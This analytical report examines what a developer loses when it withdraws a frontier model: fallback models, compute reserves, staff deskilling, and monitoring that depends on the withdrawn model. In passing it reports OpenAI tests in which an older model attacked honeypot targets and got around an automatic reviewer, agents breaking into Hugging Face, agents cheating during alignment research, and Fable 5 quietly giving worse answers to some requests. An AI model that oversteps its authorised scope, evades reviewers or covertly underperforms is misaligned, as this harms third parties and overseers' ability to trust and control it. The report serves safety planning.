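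A developer of closed models can also compare the delay from a withdrawal with its lead over the best freely downloadable models. Epoch AI put that lead at four months on average since January 2026. Even 18 days of complete standstill would use up only about 15 percent of it.

All these comparisons assume that rivals keep their current pace. They may speed up, as Meta did while OpenAI slowed down in August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. But if rivals find the same fault in their own models, or a regulator restricts everyone in the same way, a developer could lose many days of progress without falling behind them.

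### Whether the costs compound

Some people would expect the actual loss to be much larger, because AI speeds up AI research. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each frontier developer will soon have hundreds of thousands of AI workers whose only aim is to make themselves smarter. On that view, losing six days now delays the developer's next model, so it does its research with a weaker model for longer and falls further and further behind.

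Part of this argument rests on confusing time with capability. If two identical developers' progress depends only on how good their AI already is, and one is delayed by six days, that developer reaches each stage six days after the other. The delay stays at six days even if both accelerate, but the capability gap between them can grow. At 14 index points a year, a six-day delay amounts to a gap of 0.23 points. If both developers later speed up to 28 points a year, the gap becomes 0.46 points.

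Growth in computing power shrinks the delay. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If both developers add chips at that rate, the one that is six days late reaches each stage with about 2 percent more chips than the other had at that point, which helps it catch up.

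Cunningham and eight other economists also provide a way to test whether the relative gap would widen. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. They call acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue without more staff or computing power. They don't discuss withdrawals, but their condition applies to the two developers. If it holds, the leader's percentage advantage in algorithms grows over time even with staff and computing power fixed, but if the loop is weaker, the advantage fades.

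The condition holds when the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

- **The return to research** is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The economists assume that both triple each year, which gives 1.
- **The response of research effort to capability** is the proportional increase in effort from one more point on Epoch's index. They had almost no direct evidence for this.
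- **The response of capability to algorithms** is about 6.5, meaning that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points.

For a lost week to compound, each extra index point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent, since 1 / 6.5 is about 0.15. To estimate the actual increase, the economists compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assumed that AI gave engineers no clear gain at the start of that period and made them four times as productive by the end, the figure Anthropic's staff reported. That gives 9 percent per point, less than the 15 percent needed, and they thought the fourfold figure was probably too high. The loop therefore appears to have been too weak for a lost week to compound.

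It may have become stronger since. Anthropic's staff later doubled their estimate of their own productivity gain from AI, from 6-fold to 12-fold, within a few months. At 15 percent per point, research effort doubles in five points, and the frontier takes a little over four months to rise that far. If the staff's estimates are taken literally, a faster doubling than that would meet the condition. But the estimates are self-reported, and research effort also depends on computers and experiments. If a tenth of the work gets no faster with AI, going from 6-fold to 12-fold raises the overall pace by only 43 percent, or about 7 percent per point over five points.

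Two of the nine economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" in a research note for METR (2026). They wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration, because none of the evidence for bottlenecks was overwhelming.

The case against compounding is that AI may run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) write in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* that agents optimising algorithms have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit. METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and six AI models, each with up to $10,000 to spend, then made only small further gains (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). Claude Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's own exercise, but that code evidently had many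 easy improvements left, since a skilled person could make it four times faster in a day. Newer models may do better on the contest.

Progress could also compound in some areas and not in others. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions the common inference that general superintelligence would follow soon after AI research is automated. Cunningham and colleagues likewise distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that produce economic value. If progress accelerates only in the narrow skills, a delayed developer could fall further behind on coding benchmarks but not in most of what its customers pay for.

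For a withdrawal of a few weeks, the evidence supports counting the lost days once, without a multiplier for compounding. The main exception is a withdrawal that reduces the developer's funds. A developer that loses customers may buy fewer chips, which would slow its later work and could lengthen the delay. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI developers fund their spending more from outside investment than from revenue, so a withdrawal that made investors nervous might do more lasting harm than the postponed sales would.

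### What developers have not published

No developer has published the two numbers in the formula, which are its overall pace with a particular model and its pace with the replacement model. Nor has any published how long switching takes, how much agent work an interruption destroys, or how much time or money an actual withdrawal took. OpenAI said that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

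To test for compounding, Cunningham and colleagues ask developers for further data on the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the company, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and the split of research spending between staff, data, experiments and inference. They found no data on inference spending for research. OpenAI did disclose that the share of its research computing used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, but it did not give the starting share. The share could have grown from 0.01 percent to 1 percent, or from 0.5 percent to 50 percent. Withdrawing the model would free almost no computing power for other research in the first case, and half of the research computing in the second.

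Developers may not know the most important numbers. According to Kilo, which makes coding tools, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told TIME in July 2026 that he couldn't quantify the company's total acceleration because it had no measure of it. A rough estimate would be easy to get. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. A developer could ask the same managers how far their projects would get in the next 18 days with the current model, with the fallback, and with no AI. The answers would be guesses, but unlike a company-wide speed factor, they would show which teams expect to stop altogether.

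## Preparing a fallback model

The cost formula shows that a developer with a good fallback model loses little by withdrawing its newest one. But the fallback has to be running already, because the developer may get only a few hours' notice. Anthropic was in that position in June 2026, when a US government order led it to shut off its two newest models in one day.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

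Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On Thursday night Amazon told the Trump administration that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials tried for hours on Friday to persuade Anthropic to pull the model, without success.

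An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison's script, which called Fable 5 about once a minute, got its last reply just before 9:58 p.m. and its first error a minute later. Fable 5 therefore stayed up for almost nine hours after the phone call, although Outlook Business reported that the models disappeared within the 90 minutes.

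The order was an export control. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the two models. It covered foreign nationals both abroad and inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to the company that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended both models for all users because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

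Anthropic complied with the order but disputed the reason for it. It found that its older Opus 4.8 and several other models could identify the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had found with Fable 5. More than 150 security experts signed an open letter against the restrictions, according to NDTV. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that there would have been no order if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and either fixed the problem or paused access itself.

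On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations, more than 100 of them according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored global access to Fable 5 the next day (Fortune, 2026). The public had been without Fable 5 for about 18 days. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout.

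### What staff lost

There is a good public record of what customers lost, but very little about Anthropic's staff. The table separates the groups.

| Who | Access after 12 June | When access returned |
|---|---|---|
| Public users of Fable 5 | None | 1 July |
| Organisations approved for Mythos 5 | None | From 26 June, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| Anthropic staff whom the order barred | None permitted | Permission for Mythos 5 on 26 June and for Fable 5 on 30 June |
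| Other Anthropic staff | Permitted, but unknown whether they kept it | Unknown |

The order barred fewer employees than some headlines suggested. Staff on work visas could not use the models, according to The National (2026), but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* reported that green card holders, who are permanent residents, count as "US persons" and were exempt. Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign-national employees by name, which allowed the barred staff to use Mythos 5 after 14 days, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The public was still waiting for Fable 5 at that point.

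It is unclear whether the rest of the staff kept using the models. Anthropic wrote that it had suspended access "for all users", which may or may not include employees, and Financial Express' *Claude Fable’s Indian origin CTO and CPO legally locked out* noted that the company had not commented on internal access. Anthropic could have identified foreign nationals more easily among its staff than among its customers, since an employer normally has records of who may work in the country and on what terms. Agents make this harder because a shared coding agent may take instructions from both foreign nationals and other staff. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies that the controls could also cover internal tools and autonomous agents that send requests to a restricted model on behalf of foreign nationals.

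Nobody has published a figure for the effect on Anthropic's own research. Axios reported that staff felt the effect immediately, because many foreign-born employees needed the models. NDTV, relaying The New York Times, described employees asking each other what the threat was and what to tell clients. This is evidence of confusion, but it doesn't show how much work they lost.

It isn't clear which model the barred staff used instead. Opus 4.8 was the obvious choice for customers, but the order did not name Mythos Preview, an earlier and more restricted model. Cisco and the security company Dragos kept their access to it, according to Outlook Business, so Anthropic's staff may have had it too. If the barred staff worked at 90% of their usual pace for 14 days, they each lost 1.4 days of work, but the 90% figure is a guess.

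### Why customers could switch at once

Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 because Anthropic was still selling it. Willison's error message included an instruction to use it, and by the next day he was writing code with it. According to Claude Marketplaces, a small site that follows Claude products, new sessions moved to Opus 4.8 or the user's default model, while programs that specified Fable 5 got errors.

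Anthropic had also begun to use Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5 before the order. Fable 5 originally gave worse answers, without telling the user, to requests that looked like attempts to train a competing model. According to the newsletter aicentral, Anthropic apologised after complaints and said that Opus 4.8 would handle those requests, with a visible notice. The change covered only a small class of requests, but it gave the company a way to pass requests from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 before the order came.

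Timing also helped. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most customers had probably not rewritten their instructions for it or given it jobs that Opus 4.8 couldn't do. Their old setups still worked. The same order would have caused much more trouble if Fable 5 had been on sale for six months.

Staff had probably relied on the new model for longer than customers had. Outside testers had been examining Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before its 9 June launch, and Anthropic has disclosed heavy internal use of a Mythos model while that model was still in development. The customers' easy switch is therefore weak evidence that staff could switch as easily.

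### Substitution with time to plan

Most organisations that stop using a model have longer to prepare. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* that Meta and Microsoft want to rely less on other companies' AI. A company in that position can move one team at a time, run both models on the same jobs and postpone the hardest cases. If the replacement performs badly, the company can go back to Claude for a while.

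A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons has none of these options. It may have to move everyone on the same day, and it can't return to the old model if the new arrangement fails. The plans at Meta and Microsoft therefore don't show how either company would cope with suddenly losing a model. Microsoft had some experience of a quicker stop in June, when it suspended its employees' access to Fable 5 because of the model's data-retention rules, according to the news digest todai. But its staff had presumably had little time to come to rely on the model.

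The Pentagon's phase-out of Claude shows a different problem. Users may keep adopting a developer's new models while they are supposed to be leaving that developer. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk". In June, the news site Nextgov reported that parts of the National Security Agency were losing access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute, in a headline linked from *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency belongs to the Defense Department, so parts of the department had adopted a model released after the label. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the department has since moved to other models.

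When a developer plans a substitution, the useful part is the period when both models run side by side. The developer can have the same overlap before any emergency by keeping a fallback model in regular use.

### Which older models to keep running

The previous model is usually the closest substitute for the newest one, but it is also the most likely to share a fault with it. In June, Mythos 5 could not serve as a fallback for Fable 5 because the two shared one underlying model and the order covered both. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 remained available.

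A developer can benefit from keeping two older models. In an invented example, a developer works at a pace of 1 without AI and 2 with its newest model. Its previous model would give a pace of 1.9, but there is a 40 percent chance that a serious fault in the newest model affects the previous one too. An older model would give a pace of only 1.6, with a 10 percent chance of sharing the fault.

- If the developer keeps only the previous model, its expected pace after a withdrawal is 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.54.
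- If it keeps only the older model, the expected pace is 0.9 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 1, which is also 1.54.
- If it keeps both, and any fault in the older model also affects the previous one, the expected pace is 0.6 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 1.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.72.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, so the calculation is mainly useful for comparing options. It also leaves out the cost of keeping a second model ready. That cost is low while customers still pay to use the second model, as they did with Opus 4.8. After the developer stops selling it, the servers and the engineers who maintain it are needed only for internal use.

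A developer withdrawing a model also has to check whether the fallback has the same fault. Anthropic tested eight models on the one exploit in Amazon's report, and all of them could produce it, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5. If that exploit had been the concern, moving users to Opus 4.8 would have satisfied the order without removing the danger. But an administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. On that view, Opus 4.8 was acceptable because it was weaker. A developer therefore needs a specific description of the fault before it can tell which older models are safe to use.

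### Reserving computing capacity

A fallback model that normally handles a tenth of the work may suddenly have to handle all of it. Withdrawing the newest model frees its servers, and engineers can load the fallback onto them if it runs on the same chips. But loading takes time, and the freed servers may not be enough.

Suppose internal jobs keep 1,000 servers busy running the newest model. The older model makes more mistakes and has to retry, so each finished job takes 20 percent more server time and the same work needs 1,200 servers. If the developer switches all 1,000 servers to the older model, about a sixth of the work has to wait.

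In the first hours the shortage is far worse, because most of the servers are still reloading. If the developer has kept 50 spare servers with the older model loaded, those servers can handle about 4 percent of the work. That could be enough for the jobs that keep other work safe, such as monitoring agents and reviewing code before it goes live. The developer needs to rank its workloads beforehand, because an automatic queue would probably give the 50 servers to whichever team asked first.

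If the developer also withdraws the model from sale, customers will compete with it for the fallback model's capacity. In June, every Fable 5 customer was looking for a substitute on the same evening, and Anthropic was sending them to Opus 4.8. A developer that wants its safety work to continue has to reserve servers that customers can't use. Reserving them costs less if, until the fallback needs them, they run work that can stop immediately, such as low-priority experiments.

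### Instructions and tools that work with both models

In June, programs that named Fable 5 stopped with errors, even though Opus 4.8 was running and could have done many of their jobs. One remedy is for programs to specify a role, such as "coding model", and for one central setting to map each role to a model. Engineers can then redirect thousands of callers with a single change.

This setting can also hide where a model is used. National Law Review advised companies to check model names, aliases, routing and fallback behaviour for anything that still led to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. A program set to use "the newest model" might have switched to Fable 5 on 9 June without anyone deciding to switch. Developers have the same problem with internal variants, whose names may not show which model they came from.

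People who use the output should be able to see when a fallback model produced it. Anthropic called its hidden treatment of some Fable 5 requests "the wrong tradeoff", and hidden switching inside a developer could do more damage, because a team might not notice that its grading model changed halfway through an experiment. If each result is labeled with the name and version of the model that produced it, the team can at least see which results were affected and redo that part of the experiment.

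Instructions are harder to move than names, because an older model may need more detail. It may also lack a tool that the newer one uses, or accept less text at once, so a job with many long files no longer fits. A developer can keep a longer set of instructions for the fallback, but must then update both sets whenever the job changes, and engineers in a hurry are likely to forget the one they don't use. It may be less work to keep one set that works with both models and accept that the newest gets more detail than it needs.

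### Testing the fallback on real work

A fallback can get worse without any change to the model itself if engineers add a tool, rewrite a set of instructions or reorganise the code, and test the result only with the newest model. The developer can catch these failures before an emergency by regularly sending a small share of ordinary jobs to the fallback. If it sends 5 percent of its jobs and those go 10 percent slower, it loses about half a percent of its output.

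Small tests give poor estimates of quality. Suppose the newest model completes 80 percent of coding tasks and the fallback completes 74 percent. With 200 tasks for each model, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so a 6-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks each, the standard error falls to about 2 points, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer with thousands of agents should be able to collect that many results quickly, though rare jobs may never produce enough.

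A fallback model can perform well on average across the company even if one workload stops completely. It therefore makes sense to set a minimum standard for each important workload and to use another substitute wherever the fallback doesn't meet it.

### A second reserve from another developer

If a fault affects a whole family of models, a developer may have no model of its own that it can safely use. A competitor's model is less likely to have the same fault. The order of 12 June named only Anthropic's models, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed available to anyone who had a contract for it.

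However, a frontier developer would find it difficult to rely on a competitor for its most sensitive work, because it would have to send the competitor its training code. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data with Fable 5 so that it can investigate misuse, and according to todai, Microsoft stopped its employees from using the model for this reason. The competitor may also restrict the work that the developer needs done. Fable 5's safeguards against training competing models would probably flag much of another AI company's ordinary research, and Opus 4.8 would then answer those requests instead.

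Freely downloadable models avoid both problems, because the developer can run them on its own servers. They trail the best closed models by about four months, which may not matter much for drafting, routine coding and most office work. The developer would still have to test such a model for deliberately planted weaknesses, and its staff would have to adapt their instructions to it.

A second fallback model from another developer gives less protection against a government rule that applies to all developers. An official told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Such a rule could remove a competitor's best model on the same day as the developer's own, leaving only weaker ones.

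### When the older model is less safe

Falling back to an older model could make things worse if developers have improved safety since they trained it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) provides some evidence of this. In one test, the company's older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits targets in 56 percent of runs, while its newer Astra never did.

The test grew out of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. In a simulated environment, OpenAI gave each model the hardest ExploitGym tasks, some possibly unsolvable, and instructed it to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. OpenAI also planted "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving its task. The production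 safeguards were in observation-only mode, so they did not stop the model.

These conditions were meant to bring out bad behaviour, and OpenAI warned that the figures don't describe normal use. Sol's 56 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often it would attack security systems in ordinary coding jobs. Astra could still make such attempts despite its score of zero. A model that makes none in 100 runs, for example, could have a true rate as high as about 3 percent. OpenAI also designed the test after one incident and trained Astra with special attention to staying within its authorised scope, so the two models could rank the other way around on a test of another kind of overreach.

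A second test supports the same conclusion. OpenAI started each model partway through an office task, just after an automatic reviewer had refused one of its commands. The model could stop, look for a safer way, retry something similar, or exploit a badly configured setting to get past the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer, and OpenAI found it consistently more likely than Sol to respect such restrictions. This test resembles everyday internal work more than the first does, because developers rely on automatic reviewers to supervise their agents.

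Astra was also more dangerous if it misbehaved. OpenAI rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level, after it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The risk from a model depends on how often it tries something harmful and how likely it is to succeed. If Sol tried in 56 percent of runs and succeeded in 1 percent of those attempts, while Astra tried in only 1 percent of runs but succeeded half the time, Sol would cause harm in 0.56 percent of runs and Astra in 0.5 percent. The success rates and Astra's attempt rate are invented, but the example shows that a higher attempt rate doesn't by itself rule out an older model as a fallback.

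The controls around the fallback matter at least as much as the model itself. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes the production safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. If so, Sol could be an acceptable fallback for many jobs with those safeguards on, but a bad one without them. Because OpenAI was judging its own safeguards, a developer would want to repeat the test with the controls active before relying on that judgement.

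The fallback should get its own permissions for each workload. A developer may have let agents on its newest model reach the internet or change files without approval because that model respected its limits in tests. An older model that did worse in those tests should lose those permissions before it takes over. It could keep writing code for people to check, while agents with access to security systems stay paused until there is a better substitute. These restrictions would make the fallback slower than it was in any test with full permissions, so the developer should measure its speed with the restrictions in place.

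## Keeping staff and systems able to work without the model

Even a well-tested fallback model needs people who can direct it, correct it and take over the jobs it can't do. A developer may have fewer such people the longer it uses a model. Staff lose skills or never gain them, agents write code that nobody has read closely, and engineers build systems that call the model automatically. People have little reason to notice these changes while the model is available.

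In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about industrial control rooms, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong. She argued that operators who no longer do the routine work get worse at it, yet they have to take over in the hardest situations, when they need more skill than before. The most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. An engineer who supervises coding agents is in much the same position, and has to take over a lot of work at once if the company withdraws the model.

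### Evidence that people lose skills

In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of coding sessions. Staff said they used Claude in 59 percent of their work, and 55 percent said they used it for debugging every day. Some worried that their skills were fading. Engineers who hunt for a bug by hand learn how the system works by reading a lot of unrelated code, and they miss this when Claude helps them find the bug quickly.

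Other staff weren't worried. One said their skills were definitely atrophying but "could come back if they ever needed to", and another doubted coding would ever go back to the old way. During a withdrawal, staff might have to code the old way for a few weeks, so their skills would have to come back within days to be of much use.

Staff also asked Claude questions that they used to ask colleagues. One employee estimated that 80 to 90 percent of their questions went to Claude. Without it, those questions would go back to colleagues, who may no longer know the answers.

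The study recorded what people said about their own skills but didn't test those skills. The answers weren't anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledged that keen users may have been more likely to reply. The data are from August 2025, when the company's best models were much weaker than those of 2026.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower, which the paper reports as a 17 percent gap, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The effect size was 0.74 standard deviations, which is fairly large, though a sample of 52 is too small to estimate it precisely. The gap was widest on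 debugging questions.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four participants who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Two others had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it, and averaged 86 percent. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, but larger experiments fit this pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites one with 211 participants in which access to AI raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who used it to explain concepts. It also cites trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help lowered later unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

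These experiments are about learning. Experts who stop practising can lose skills they already have, which is known as deskilling. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* takes its title from a newer word for novices who never become good. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling among doctors. That study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), covered 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. It counted only procedures done without AI, in the three months before and after the introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648).

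The 95 percent confidence interval for this drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the study wasn't randomised, and differences in the patients or the season may have contributed to the drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a later Norwegian trial, still describes the evidence as scarce.

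Programmers in Italy went through something closer to a withdrawal in 2023, when the country temporarily lost access to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied 36,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub. Summarising their results, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that experienced programmers became slightly slower at routine tasks, while less experienced ones became faster and wrote better code. But ChatGPT was only a few months old then and couldn't carry out long tasks by itself, so people lost much less than they would if a current model were withdrawn.

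### How far this applies to frontier engineers

Anthropic describes the participants in the Trio experiment as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. They knew how to program but were new to the library. Engineers at a frontier developer are often in the same position because they keep having to learn new internal tools. The result therefore probably applies best to whatever the company has built since agents took over most of the coding. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with agents than with the chat assistant they tested, since an agent requires even less thought from its user.

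The Polish result is harder to apply to programming. It suggests that experts can get worse within three months, but a doctor has to spot a growth on a moving image, while a programmer can look things up, run the code and try again. Engineers who supervise agents also keep practising skills such as reading code and judging designs. I expect experienced engineers to get somewhat slower at writing code by hand, and to have much more trouble with recent code that they never learned. New staff who have always worked with agents could have both problems.

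If staff have lost skills, a withdrawal costs more mainly when they have to work without any AI, as in the earlier cost example. The loss matters less if there is a good fallback model, though staff still need to notice when that model is wrong.

### Code that nobody has read closely

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and the company's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once, some writing code and others checking it for mistakes. Bun's whole test suite passed after 11 days, with one engineer in charge. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

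He read a lot of the new code himself, but nobody could read all of it closely in 11 days. By July the Rust version had grown to about 780,000 lines. Reading it carefully at an assumed 200 lines an hour would take one person 3,900 hours, or about two years.

If Anthropic withdrew all of its models, Bun's engineers could probably still maintain it. The new code closely follows the old, so people who knew the Zig version can navigate it. The tests make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in. An engineer could look up the matching part of the old code, make a change and run the tests.

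This would work less well for some bugs. The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work but broke), all of which the team has fixed. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but behave differently. For example, Bun's "assert" check in Zig always runs the expression inside it, but the Rust check that replaced it drops that expression from the released program. One such expression updated a list that Bun's development server needed. Someone comparing the two versions line by line could easily miss this, and knowing Zig well wouldn't help much.

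Engineers could also start with the riskiest parts. About 27,000 lines are in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler can't guarantee that the program uses memory correctly. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read those in 135 hours, or less than four weeks.

Bun is a favourable case because people wrote the original and knew it well. Code that agents write from scratch has no older version to consult, and the agents may have written the tests too. *Needle in the Repo* (2026), a benchmark for maintainable code, found that AI tools often produce the required behaviour through shortcuts that make the code harder to change later, and that ordinary tests don't reveal this. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarises interviews by Starr and Storey (2025) in which developers found AI helpful at first but then had more difficulty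 debugging code they hadn't written.

*Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment by Borg and colleagues that found no systematic disadvantage when new developers took over code that others had written with AI. The paper offers the hypothesis that careful engineering practice matters more than whether AI was involved. In the experiment, people wrote the code with an AI assistant, so the result may not hold for code that agents produce mostly on their own.

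Anthropic released the first version of Claude Code with the Rust port of Bun on 17 June, five days after it suspended Fable 5 for all users. Willison later searched the installed program and found the names of 563 Rust source files. Code that a model wrote can therefore go into wide use while the model is suspended. Sumner doesn't say which model his team used to maintain the port in those weeks.

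### Systems that call the model by themselves

Since the port, Bun's team has run a fuzzer around the clock, feeding the program huge numbers of odd inputs to see what breaks. When the fuzzer finds a bug, it automatically sends it to Claude, which writes a fix for a person to review. By July this had produced around 15 proposed fixes, few enough for engineers to write themselves. Other automated systems that call Claude do far more work, such as the one that reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code.

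People can forget that a system depends on the model, because nobody has to decide to use it each time. These dependencies also form chains. If one agent writes a fix, a second reviews it and a third checks the review for signs of trouble, withdrawing the model they share breaks all three steps.

When a check depends on the model, engineers have to choose what happens if the model doesn't answer. The check can block the work (failing closed) or let it through unchecked (failing open). A code reviewer that fails closed may stop the whole company from merging code. One that fails open causes no delay, but it may be days before anyone realises that code isn't being reviewed. Monitoring and security checks should normally fail closed, with a named person who can approve urgent exceptions.

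### Safety work that depends on the same model

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that do alignment research, the work of getting models to behave as intended. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes and used the score to plan its next attempt. The agents found methods that reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour tested, such as deceiving users or leaking private information.

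Anthropic reported that, for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. Anthropic doesn't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, researchers who lost these agents could test far fewer ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the human researchers received $150 an hour.

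Opus 4.8 also supervised the work. One copy read the code for each proposed method and blocked forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test data. After the runs, Opus 4.8 reviewed every transcript that a separate scan had flagged for cheating, and the team's final count was 39 cases among 1,601 methods. If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 4.8 during the study, it would have lost both the AI researchers and most of their supervision.

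Losing a monitor and the agents it watches at the same time isn't very dangerous, because the agents stop too. The danger is greater when the agents run on a different model from the monitor. Suppose a developer's newest model monitors 1,000 agents, of which 600 run on that model and 400 on an older one. Withdrawing the newest model stops the 600 but leaves the 400 running with no monitor. If the developer then moves the other 600 jobs to the older model, it has 1,000 unmonitored agents. A withdrawal can therefore remove a safeguard as well as a risk, so the developer needs a replacement monitor running before it moves the work.

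Security testing can also depend on the model. Claude carried out 11 rounds of security review on Bun after the port. At Anthropic, 48.9 percent of the security team's use of Claude Code in August 2025 was for understanding code, especially its security implications. If a developer withdraws a model because it may have planted weaknesses, the security team has to check a large amount of code without the tool it uses to read code.

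How much protection the developer loses by withdrawing the model depends on what is wrong with it. A model that hides its own misbehaviour was probably already a poor monitor of its own copies. But if the problem is a jailbreak that only outsiders could use, the model may have been monitoring internal work well, and the developer might keep using it for that purpose only.

Some safety research can move to a different model. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the job of aligning an early version of Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 is slightly weaker than Opus 4.8 (156 points on Epoch's index, compared with 158). In about 60 hours, it brought the early version to an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The job was easier than the one in the main study because Sonnet 5 could only create training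 data, not invent new training methods. Both models also come from Anthropic and may share faults.

### Countermeasures and their costs

The simplest way to keep skills is to schedule work without the newest model. The company in the earlier example works at 1.5 times its unaided pace with its newest model and 1.35 times with its fallback. If everyone uses the fallback for one day a month, the company loses 1.2 days of progress a year, compared with 4 days if everyone works without any AI on those days.

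In an 18-day withdrawal with no fallback, that company lost 2.4 fewer days if its staff were at full skill than if they were out of practice. Counting only the delay they prevent, the AI-free days would be worthwhile only if such withdrawals happened more than five times in three years, even if one day a month kept everyone at full skill, which no study has shown. It makes more sense for most staff to practise with the fallback, and for only the few who would run critical jobs by hand to practise without AI. Those few also become better at catching the model's mistakes while it is still in use. Anthropic uses the term "paradox of supervision" for the problem that people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but using Claude too much may erode those skills.

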